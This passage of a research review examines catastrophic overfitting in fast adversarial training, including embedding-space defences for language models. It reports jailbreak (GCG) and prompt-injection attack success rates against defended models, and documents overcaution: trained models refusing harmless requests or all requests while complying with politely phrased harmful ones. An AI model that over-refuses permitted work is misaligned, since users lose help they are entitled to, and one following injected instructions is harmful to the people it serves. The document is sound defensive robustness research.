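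Training Gemma 2B with one-step CAPO, with the step size set to the radius, lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points. That would leave it at 7.5%, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training, but on 40 requests these rates amount to only three and seven successes. The one-step model lost slightly more accuracy on general-knowledge and science questions than the ten-step model.

This result shows that one-step training can protect against a text attack. But Xhonneux and colleagues tested the model only with GCG, so they did not rule out collapse. A model could resist GCG and still fail against a multi-step attack on its embeddings.

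The run may also have been too short to collapse. CAPO training takes 360 weight updates. The CIFAR-10 run that collapsed around epoch 23 had made about 9,000 by then, assuming the usual batch size of 128. Elimadi's training from scratch would have taken about 19,000 if it used the same batch size as the later runs. Xhonneux and colleagues also froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices (LoRA), which limits how far a model can adapt to its training attack. Update counts are a crude way to compare such different models, but the one clear failure did come from long training of a whole network.

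### Cheaper attacks on a smaller copy

He et al. reduce the computation needed for latent training without reducing the number of attack steps. They run the attack, whose eight steps take about two-thirds of the computation, on a smaller copy of the model and then apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. They make the copy by removing the neurons with the lowest scores, where a neuron's score is the size of its activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. They prove that the copy's attack steps stay close to the full model's as long as the removed neurons have a low combined score.

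The table shows GCG's success rate against Pythia-1.4B after training with copies of different sizes. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on film reviews and 96% on spam detection.

| Neurons removed from the copy | Film reviews | Spam detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 25%, lowest scores | 33% | 8% |
| 50%, lowest scores | 89% | 76% |
| 75%, lowest scores | 95% | – |
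| 25%, at random | 95% | – |

Removing a quarter of the neurons cut the computation per training step by about 20% and did little harm. Removing half eliminated most of the protection, even though the attack still took eight steps and accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed high.

These failed models are worth testing for collapse. They may have learned to resist perturbations from the smaller copy while remaining vulnerable to those computed on the full model, which would satisfy the second and third marks. Alternatively, the copy's perturbations may have been nearly harmless from the start, and the models never became robust. The comparison with random removal fits this second explanation well, because a poor choice of neurons did as much damage as removing three times as many. Only a continuous attack on the full model at several points during training could distinguish these explanations.

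### Theory and mixed training

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why perturbing embeddings should protect against adversarial text. They analyse a simplified transformer that receives several solved regression problems and must predict the answer to a new one. During training, an attacker moves the embedding of each solved example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker changes some of the original inputs. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the test error, and this bound falls as ε grows.

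The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. If the matrix stretches a direction tenfold, an input change of 0.1 moves the embedding by 1, which may be further than any change seen in training. If it shrinks a direction almost to zero, the model loses information. The bound is best when the singular values are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore add to CAT a penalty on the variance of the singular values, and report a better balance between robustness and usefulness on six language models under six attacks.

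The theory's training objective uses the true worst-case perturbation, whereas real training uses one found in a few gradient steps, so the theory leaves out the inaccurate attacks that cause collapse. A larger radius improves the bound, but in image training it also makes one-step attacks less reliable and collapse more likely. The theory therefore does not show that a larger radius is safe when the attack takes only one or a few steps.

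MixAT (Dékány et al., 2025) trains on some adversarial text as well as on perturbed embeddings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT's running time as comparable to CAT's and CAPO's. The added text directly addresses the gap between the two budgets. It might also make training more stable, since occasional multi-step examples were enough to prevent collapse in some image experiments. MixAT's benefit is not evidence that CAT had collapsed, though, because adversarial text should help against text attacks either way.

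### Continuous training against prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material, such as an email or a web page, that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried continuous training as a low-compute defence for Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted ten adjustable vectors into or next to each injected instruction and optimized them for five or ten steps to make the model follow it. They then updated the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favour one answer over another.

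The table compares six configurations with static training, in which the injected text comes from fixed templates. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Attack success | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 46.5% |
| Static text | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Vectors scattered through the injection, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Vectors scattered through the injection, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% |
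| Vectors between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Vectors between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| Vectors at the end, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| Vectors at the end, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% |

None of the continuous configurations beat static training. The best two came close on attack success but did much worse on MMLU-Pro. The comparison somewhat favours static training, because the attacks in this test also follow fixed templates. Such attacks had similarly low success rates against an earlier static defence, but adaptive attacks, which keep refining the injected text, succeeded against it more than 95% of the time.

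These results provide little information about collapse. All six models resisted most of the text attacks, and Chen and colleagues did not attack them with stronger continuous optimization. The benefit of ten steps over five could come from a larger budget as well as from a better search. Chen and colleagues mention no radius, so the optimizer's step size sets the practical limit. The optimizer moves each coordinate by roughly 0.0005 per step, so ten steps can reach about twice as far as five.

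The loss may have contributed to the poor results. DPO normally evaluates its frozen reference model on the attacked input, which Xhonneux and colleagues found unstable. Chen and colleagues' loss, SecPO, evaluates the reference model on the clean input instead, but they used it only with text attacks. Training on text from an adaptive search reduced the success rate of one adaptive attack on the same Llama model from 100% to 29.2% with DPO and to 12.3% with SecPO. Training with continuous attacks and the SecPO loss would show how much DPO contributed to the earlier poor results.

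### Refusals and hidden gradients

A model that refuses every request resists every attack, much like an image classifier that always gives the same answer. When Xhonneux and colleagues varied CAPO's radius on Gemma 2B, one version came close to this extreme. It was the most resistant to GCG but scored zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would give about 25%.

Milder cases are easy to miss because standard knowledge tests often leave out the chat formatting that triggers refusals. When Xhonneux and colleagues restored this formatting for 5,700 MMLU questions, the original Zephyr refused none, the R2D2 version refused 308, and the CAT version refused 217. The R2D2 model also refused to tell a story when the request was a command, but agreed when it was a polite question. It would also comply with some harmful requests if they were phrased politely. Such a model has overfitted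 to the wording of its training requests, which is a different fault from overfitting to an attack.

Fine-tuning alone does not explain the robustness. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3 with the CAPO loss but without perturbations, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points in either direction.

Gradient masking is harder to exclude. Xhonneux and colleagues conclude that it is not a problem because, after they removed the radius limit and ran the attack for 200 steps, it made every model produce the harmful answer. This shows that the gradients are useful over long distances, but they might still be misleading near the original embeddings, a region that an attack without a radius limit can leave. A gradient-free search within the original radius would be a better check.

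They also found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under a continuous attack and the loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models, apparently versions of Gemma trained at different radii. The correlation suggests that robustness to both attacks rises with the radius. With so few models, all trained by the same method, it cannot show that robustness to one attack would still track robustness to the other if a model collapsed.

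### An experiment that would settle the question

A convincing test would train the same model with one, two and ten attack steps, changing nothing else. It should include short LoRA fine-tuning, which most defences use, and long training of all the weights, as in Elimadi's failed run. It would also need several radii and at least three random seeds, because many of the collapses in image training appeared only at large radii or only in some runs.

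At regular intervals, the researchers would save the model and measure five things on a fixed set of training and held-out prompts:

1. Its behaviour without an attack, on harmful and harmless requests.
2. Its resistance to the training attack.
3. Its resistance to a 100-step attack within the same radius, with several random starts and step sizes.
4. Its resistance to perturbations found without its gradients, either by random search or by attacking an earlier checkpoint.
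5. Its resistance to text attacks, as a separate result.

For a general language model such as GPT-2, next-token loss could replace the share of harmful requests answered as the metric. The quick PGD check that Wong and colleagues used during image training would work equally well on embeddings. They also found that PGD perturbations of collapsed models tend to end well inside the budget rather than near its edge. Recording the length of each δᵢ would show whether language models are also vulnerable to such small perturbations.

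The results would distinguish the main explanations as follows.

| Explanation | Training attack | 100-step attack, same radius | Search without the model's gradients, same radius | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | fails | fails early in training, then suddenly succeeds | may succeed | answered |
| Never robust | may fail | succeeds throughout | may succeed | answered |
| Masked gradients | fails | fails | succeeds | answered |
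| Blanket refusal | fails | fails | fails | refused |
| Robust only to continuous attacks | fails | fails | fails | answered, but text attacks succeed |

The extra measurements would take little compute. A 100-step attack with five starts takes about 1,000 passes per prompt, so running it on 40 prompts at 20 checkpoints would take about 800,000 passes. That is about one and a half times as many as a CAPO training run and less than 0.5% of the number R2D2 requires.

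## Whether one mechanism explains the cases

Researchers have proposed four main explanations of catastrophic overfitting:

- **Narrow search:** the training attack covers only a predictable part of the budget, and the model becomes robust only there.
- **Lost linearity:** the loss stops being locally linear, so one gradient no longer leads to a damaging perturbation.
- **Label leakage:** the perturbation gives away the correct label.
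- **Weight drift:** the weights move in a direction that hardly affects the training loss.

All four explanations have support from single-step L-infinity training on CIFAR-10, where most of the experiments were done. In other settings, many of the measurements needed to test them are missing. In every case, the attack stops finding damaging perturbations while the training loss stays low, but how it fails differs from norm to norm.

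### Narrow search

Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, attribute catastrophic overfitting to the fixed length of the FGSM step. The network is trained at only one distance from each image, so it can be right at that distance and wrong at shorter ones. To measure this, they tested about 100 points along the FGSM step for images that the network classified correctly at both ends. They call the share of these images that were misclassified at one or more of those points "distortion".

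In a 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run at 8/255, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD-7 collapsed. The distortion disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, and robustness returned. After epoch 72, robustness collapsed again and did not recover.

Kim and colleagues' remedy provides stronger evidence than this correlation. It keeps the FGSM direction but checks a few evenly spaced points along it, then trains on the nearest one that the network gets wrong. With three points, accuracy under AutoAttack after 200 epochs was 32.3%, compared with 0.0% for FGSM with a random start and 34.8% for PGD-2. The FGSM direction was therefore still useful, and the problem was the length of the step. That length had to suit the individual image, since ordinary training still collapsed when it was given the same average step length as their method in each epoch.

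*SORA* calls a similar pattern "epsilon overfitting". The table shows the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks at several attack radii. The first had collapsed during FGSM training.

| Attack radius | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-10-trained, under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% |
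| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% |

A larger radius should make an attack stronger, as it does for the PGD-trained network, but the collapsed network's accuracy more than doubles between 3/255 and 5/255. The collapsed network is more accurately described as overfitting to a range of step lengths than as memorizing one radius. Its accuracy is much higher at 5/255 than at 9/255, although 9/255 is closer to the usual training radius of 8/255, and it beats the PGD-trained network under FGSM at every radius from 5/255 up.

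The *SORA* training method tries to find the right length from the slope of the loss. Suppose the loss is quadratic along the attack direction, and let r be the slope after a step of length α divided by the slope at the start. The loss then peaks at

α* = α / (1 − r)

If a step of 8/255 reverses the slope completely, r is −1 and the peak is at 4/255. If the slope falls to half its original value, the peak is at 16/255. When r is 1 or more, the loss has no peak in that direction, and the method uses the longest step it allows. In practice, the method replaces α in the numerator with a small constant, estimates r from earlier batches, and draws a separate step length between zero and α* for each pixel value.

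*SORA* attributes collapse to a lack of variety in the perturbations, but its ablation on PathMNIST suggests that choosing a suitable length matters more. Removing the random draw hardly changed accuracy under PGD-10 (45.35%, against 45.56% for the full method), while removing the slope-based choice of length cut it to 17.23%. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the method used the maximum length almost throughout training, so adapting the length cannot explain its stability. The random draws and the random start may matter more there.

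Restricting perturbations to a tiny, predictable part of the budget does not always cause collapse. PGD-10 training stayed stable when Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved every perturbation to a corner of the budget. Collapse also does not require perturbations of a fixed length, since it can occur when training on DeepFool perturbations, which vary in length and shrink until they are harmless. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that the resulting decision boundaries are totally different from those after an FGSM collapse.

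The narrow-search explanation carries over to L1 budgets if "narrow" means that an attack changes few coordinates. Training with ten-step SLIDE collapsed when each step changed 1% of the coordinates but not when it changed 5%. Under L0, shortening the perturbation exposes only a small part of the model's weakness, so the attack must be changing the wrong pixels or giving them the wrong colours. Narrow search therefore covers several explanations, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

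### Lost linearity

The strongest evidence that lost linearity explains catastrophic overfitting is that Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty for misaligned gradients prevented it on CIFAR-10 and restored robustness in PGD-2 training at 16/255. In their four-filter network, removing one noise-amplifying filter restored most of the gradient alignment, which shows that a single filter can make the loss less linear.

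Timing supports the explanation too. *SORA* tracks PertAlign, the cosine between the input gradient at the start of the attack and the gradient at the resulting adversarial image. Training computes nearly all of both gradients anyway, so the measure costs almost nothing. For a small step of length α in direction v,

1 − PertAlign ≈ ½ α² ‖h⊥‖², where h = Hv / ‖g‖

Here h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to the gradient g, and H is again the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. PertAlign therefore detects curvature that changes the gradient's direction, but for small steps it misses curvature that changes only its length.

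In one FGSM run, PertAlign and gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Pan saw a longer warning period of 200 to 300 batches, during which the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 before robustness dropped.

A network can lose local linearity without losing robustness. Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, trained a five-layer convolutional network with FGSM at 16/255. Its robustness kept rising after gradient alignment had fallen considerably. Robustness declined between epochs 20 and 60 but recovered while alignment stayed near zero. When they added a gradient alignment penalty, robustness never declined. They conclude that linearity is probably sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary.

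The first half of that conclusion is based on one small network, and the second half depends on the attack used for evaluation. Sivashankar and Selvam evaluated with PGD-10 on 1,000 images, and ten steps can miss adversarial examples when the loss is very irregular. Testing with a stronger attack would show whether the recovery was real.

Results on harder datasets also raise doubts about whether linearity is enough. On PathMNIST, *SORA* reports at most 8.65% accuracy under PGD-10 for five strengths of the alignment penalty. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Kim and colleagues found that training with the penalty collapsed at epoch 67. By epoch 89 the distortion had fallen to zero and the penalty seemed to be working again, but accuracy under PGD-7 was still nearly zero.

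The final Tiny ImageNet network classified 47.6% of unaltered test images correctly, 3.8% under FGSM and none under AutoAttack. A typical collapsed network still resists one-step attacks, but this one no longer did, so it was more like an ordinary non-robust network. A nearly linear loss lets FGSM find damaging perturbations, but it does not guarantee that the network will learn to resist them. These failures also do not show that collapse can begin while the loss is linear, because adding a penalty does not guarantee high alignment throughout training.

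*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2026) attributes collapse to the rapid growth of a different set of second derivatives, the mixed Hessian. Unlike the input Hessian H, it comes from differentiating the loss once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights:

M = ∂²ℓ / ∂x ∂θ

When an update changes the weights by Δθ, the input gradient changes by approximately MΔθ, where M is the mixed Hessian. If M is large, even a small update can change the attack's direction. For example, the invented loss ℓ = 50θx is linear in x, but changing θ from 0.01 to −0.01 changes the input gradient from 0.5 to −0.5 and reverses the FGSM step. The mixed Hessian can therefore be large even when the loss is locally linear in the input, so the two explanations are related but not the same.

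The proposed remedy is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The paper reports that one-step training with this penalty does not collapse and matches or exceeds the robustness of multi-step training. Adding the penalty to multi-step training also improved robustness. Since multi-step training rarely collapses, the penalty must have some benefit beyond preventing collapse, so its success in one-step training is weaker evidence for the proposed cause.

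The mixed Hessian is also linked to L0 training, because the bound Zhong and colleagues use in their rough-loss argument includes a constant that limits mixed derivatives of the network's outputs. Tracking M during L0 training would show whether it also grows there.

### Label leakage

In both one-step L0 training and Elimadi's language model, the perturbations may reveal the correct label. A network that learned to use this information could classify its training examples correctly without becoming robust.

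The class patterns that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used in their L2 experiments test a related idea, because they put an easy clue in the images themselves. In their main experiments, they added these patterns to CIFAR-10 images and trained classifiers using FGSM at radii of 4/255 and 6/255, where training normally works. Patterns about as strong as the radius caused collapse, while much weaker or stronger ones did no harm. The attacker could not fully erase a pattern about as strong as the radius, but the pattern alone was not enough for robust classification, so the network had to combine it with the ordinary content of the image.

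To find out what the network had learned, they tested it on images with the patterns of other classes. Before the collapse, at around epoch 8, it used both the pattern and the image content. Afterwards it relied on the pattern alone. In another version of the experiment, they removed everything in the images that overlapped with the patterns, so that the network did not need to combine the two. No combination of pattern strength and radius then caused a collapse, and curvature stayed low.

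These interventions show that the data can cause a collapse. They do not show that perturbations leak the label, because the patterns that revealed the label were added to the images. After the collapse, the FGSM perturbations no longer resembled those patterns and looked like high-frequency noise. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose instead that combining easy and difficult features makes the loss more curved. In their account, the curvature eventually makes FGSM ineffective, and the network can then ignore the difficult features.

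The measurements support this sequence. Curvature rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD, but under FGSM it kept growing and ended 100 times higher. Training on unmodified CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 produced the same two phases.

Natural images may contain similar clues. Removing high frequencies from CIFAR-10 prevented collapse at 8/255 and raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 47.0%. At 16/255, robust accuracy stayed at 0.0%, so high-frequency features are at most part of the cause.

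Lin, Yu and Liu studied training examples whose adversarial perturbations lower the loss instead of raising it, in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024). In a run at 16/255, a few of these examples appeared before the collapse. Their number grew 19-fold in the epoch of the collapse and reached about 66 times its level before the collapse in the next epoch. When they were left out of training, the collapse came later but still happened, so training on them speeds up the collapse but does not start it.

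Such perturbations could carry label information, or they could just overshoot a peak in the loss and end where the loss is lower than at the start.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* makes the most direct claim of leakage, that FGSM perturbations contain a weak backdoor trigger for each class and the network comes to depend on it. The paper tests this by keeping a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalizing perturbations that resemble their class average. With FGSM from a random start at 16/255, the penalty raised final accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 0.00% to 14.76%.

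However, the penalty also makes perturbations more varied, so the narrow-search explanation would account for its success equally well. Two other measurements are evidence against a strong class trigger. Perturbations for different classes formed separate groups in a stable network but overlapped completely after a collapse, and perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training. In the paper's interpretation, the overlap suggests that the network processes adversarial inputs along a separate pathway and that class triggers make up only a small part of the perturbation.

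In Pan's comparison on CIFAR-10, LIET, which is designed to remove label information, was among the best fast methods, scoring 49.99% under AutoAttack. FGSM-PGI, which reuses earlier perturbations as starting points, scored nearly the same (49.89%), so the comparison does not single out label leakage as the cause.

A transplant experiment would be more informative. Researchers could take a perturbation computed for an image of a cat and add it to an image of a truck. If a collapsed network then tended to classify the result as a cat, the perturbation would contain usable label information. The same test would work for L0 perturbations.

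### Weight drift

To study collapse through the weights, Pan saved the current weights and their running average every 100 batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Between the last healthy checkpoint and the first collapsed one, the current weights' accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while their accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout this period.

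Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each step. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along these paths, even though the network lost 69–77% of its robustness on the paths to collapsed weights. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to bring the weights back. A three-step evaluation attack also fails to detect the lost robustness.

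The flat path explains the persistence of the damage better than it explains the movement of the weights. In Pan's theory, the movement is random drift, but three runs with different seeds all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, which is surprisingly regular for a random process. Images also became vulnerable in a similar order in two independently trained networks, starting with those the network had classified by the smallest margin. Pan acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction, so something other than chance must be moving the weights.

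Pan's safeguard of resetting the weights to their running average works well with Pan's own training method, which also penalizes differences between the network's outputs for unaltered and attacked images. In one run, resetting after the usual eight-point drop in held-out accuracy led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a ten-point threshold, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

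A reset at a fixed epoch, with no monitoring, gave 49.99% on the same seed, which confirms that the averaged weights are responsible for the rescue. But choosing that epoch required knowing when the run would collapse. The remedy has other limits:

- It does not rescue plain FGSM training, because the average eventually follows the weights. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.34%, about the same as the 37.28% that plain FGSM already scores in the benchmark.
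- Pulling the weights towards the average continuously is less reliable. A gentle pull failed in one of five runs, and a stronger one ruined training.
- It relies on held-out images to reveal the collapse. In one run without resets, accuracy under PGD-10 on those images stayed near 59% although the final model scored only about 7.5% under AutoAttack on the test set.

Researchers disagree about where in the network the change happens. The backdoor paper found unusually large weights in collapsed networks, and penalizing these outliers prevented collapse in all three runs at 16/255. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) reports that removing "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which help only against single-step attacks, partly restores robustness. Pan found a more widespread change. Restoring the most altered parts of a collapsed network to their earlier values raised held-out accuracy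 under PGD-10 only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. A few weights may therefore be enough to start a collapse in some networks, but repairing them usually doesn't undo the full change.

### The explanations compared across cases

In the table, "measured" means that an experiment on that case bears directly on the explanation. "Inferred" means that a result fits the explanation but has other plausible interpretations. "Untested" means that neither kind of evidence has been found so far.

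| Case | Narrow search | Lost linearity | Label leakage | Weight drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step L-infinity (FGSM) | Measured: choosing a length for each image prevents collapse | Measured: alignment falls before robustness | Measured, mixed: a class penalty helps, but perturbations overlap between classes | Measured: the training loss is nearly flat along the path |
| One-step L-infinity (DeepFool) | Measured, against a fixed length: steps vary and become too short | Untested | Untested | Untested |
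| PGD-2, large L-infinity radius | Inferred: each step is long | Measured: the alignment penalty restores robustness | Untested | Untested |
| One-step L2, large radius | Untested | Inferred: collapse begins at a similar step length | Inferred: class patterns in the images cause collapse at a smaller radius | Untested |
| Ten-step L1 | Measured: moving more coordinates prevents collapse | Inferred, against: the alignment penalty does not help in one-step training | Untested | Untested |
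| One-step L0 | Measured, against a wrong length; inferred for wrong pixels | Measured, mixed: the alignment penalty fails, but the loss is rough in the weights | Inferred: attacked images are easier to classify | Untested |
| One-step segmentation | Measured: performance dips between the two training radii | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Vision transformers | Inferred: some two-step examples prevent collapse | Inferred: later layers amplify perturbations more after collapse | Untested | Untested |
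| One-step language model | Untested | Inferred: one-step and ten-step losses differ enormously | Inferred: the loss under attack is suspiciously low | Untested |

The L0, segmentation and language-model rows are weaker evidence than the others, because those models may never have been robust. Even a well-supported explanation of their final state would not explain a loss of robustness.

Only one row has direct evidence for weight drift, but this explanation would be the easiest to test elsewhere because many training programs already keep a running average of the weights. Researchers could compare that average with the current weights during ten-step L1 training, where the collapse is clear, and then repeat the interpolation. If the averaged weights stayed robust and the path between the averaged and current weights was flat, Pan's description would apply beyond FGSM.

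### What the remedies reveal

If all collapses had the same specific cause, a remedy that removed it should work under every norm, at least after some adjustment. The next table compares five types of remedy and leaves out L2, where one-step training is stable at the usual radii.

| Remedy | L-infinity | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize misaligned gradients | Works on CIFAR-10, fails on some harder datasets | No gain over FGSM with a random start | 0.0% robust accuracy |
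| Penalize loss-lowering perturbations | Works on CIFAR-10, unreliable on Tiny ImageNet | Untested | 0.1% robust accuracy |
| Penalize changes in the outputs (NuAT) | Works on CIFAR-10, much weaker on CIFAR-100 | Works if the radius grows gradually | 51.9% robust accuracy |
| Take more attack steps | Works in nearly all runs | Fails if each step moves too few coordinates | 36.2% robust accuracy with 20 steps |
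| Cover more of the budget, one step | Stronger noise works up to a point | Denser steps work | More pixels do not help |

No remedy works in every case, which is evidence against a single specific cause. Covering more of the perturbation budget helps under L-infinity and L1, as the narrow-search explanation predicts, but one-step L0 training fails even when the attack can change six times as many pixels. More attack steps help under L-infinity and L0, but under L1 they don't make up for moving too few coordinates.

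The alignment penalty transfers especially poorly, perhaps because it measures linearity at the wrong points, as the L1 results suggested. *SORA* notes that curvature tends to be higher in adversarial directions than in the random ones that the penalty uses. The penalty's failure under L1 and L0 therefore does not rule out lost linearity as the cause of catastrophic overfitting.

Penalties on changes in the network's outputs transfer best across the cases. They apply at the points the training attack produces, and they also limit any benefit from leaked labels, so their success supports both lost linearity and label leakage as explanations.

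Researchers could separate the two explanations by penalizing low PertAlign during L0 training. This penalty would compare gradients at the unaltered and attacked images without directly making the outputs agree. If it worked, where the original penalty took its measurements would explain why that penalty failed. If it did not, the incentive to use leaked labels would become a more likely explanation.

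NuAT's results also show that poor transfer does not necessarily indicate a different mechanism. In Pan's comparison on CIFAR-100, NuAT scored only 14.41% under AutoAttack. Pan's own method, which includes a similar penalty, scored 11.20% with a high penalty weight but about 27% with a lower one. Unsuitable settings may likewise explain some of the failures in the table.

### Causes, symptoms and levels of description

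Experiments that change one factor give better evidence about causes than training curves do. Such experiments show that the training attack and the data both play a causal role. Choosing a better step length for each image prevents collapse, and adding class patterns to the images can cause it. The loss of linearity also looks like a cause in L-infinity training, because it appears before robustness falls and penalizing it can prevent collapse.

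Distortion along the FGSM direction is better seen as a symptom than a cause, since Kim and colleagues found a network that was not robust even though it had no distortion. Perturbations that lower the loss are also a symptom, becoming common during the collapse, but they speed it up too. Leaving them out of training only delays the collapse.

Resetting the weights mostly undoes a collapse rather than removing its cause. If the attack, the data and the training loss stay the same, the weights can take the same path again. In one difficult run, Pan recorded five collapses within 31 epochs. The backdoor paper reports a similar pattern. Collapsed networks recovered temporarily after one epoch of training on unaltered images, but the collapse tended to return.

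For FGSM, the four explanations can fit together as one sequence. As the network learns to combine different features, the loss becomes more curved. PGD follows the curve, and training on the examples it finds limits the curvature. FGSM takes one long step, so it begins to miss the damaging perturbations. Its examples become easy to classify, perhaps partly because they reveal the label. The training loss then stays low, so training doesn't move the weights back towards a robust solution.

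In this account, lost linearity and weight drift describe the same event, the first in terms of how the loss behaves as the input changes and the second in terms of how the weights change. The mixed Hessian connects the two because it measures how a weight update alters the input gradient. Label leakage describes what the network gains from the change, and narrow search explains why training does not prevent it.

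No experiment has followed this whole sequence in a single run, and there is even less evidence for it under other norms. Saying that the attack no longer finds damaging perturbations in every case mostly restates the second and third marks of collapse. A useful explanation has to specify how the attack fails. FGSM steps are too long, DeepFool steps become too short, SLIDE moves too few coordinates, and one-step L0 attacks apparently select the wrong pixels or colours. Nobody has yet shown what goes wrong for the language model.
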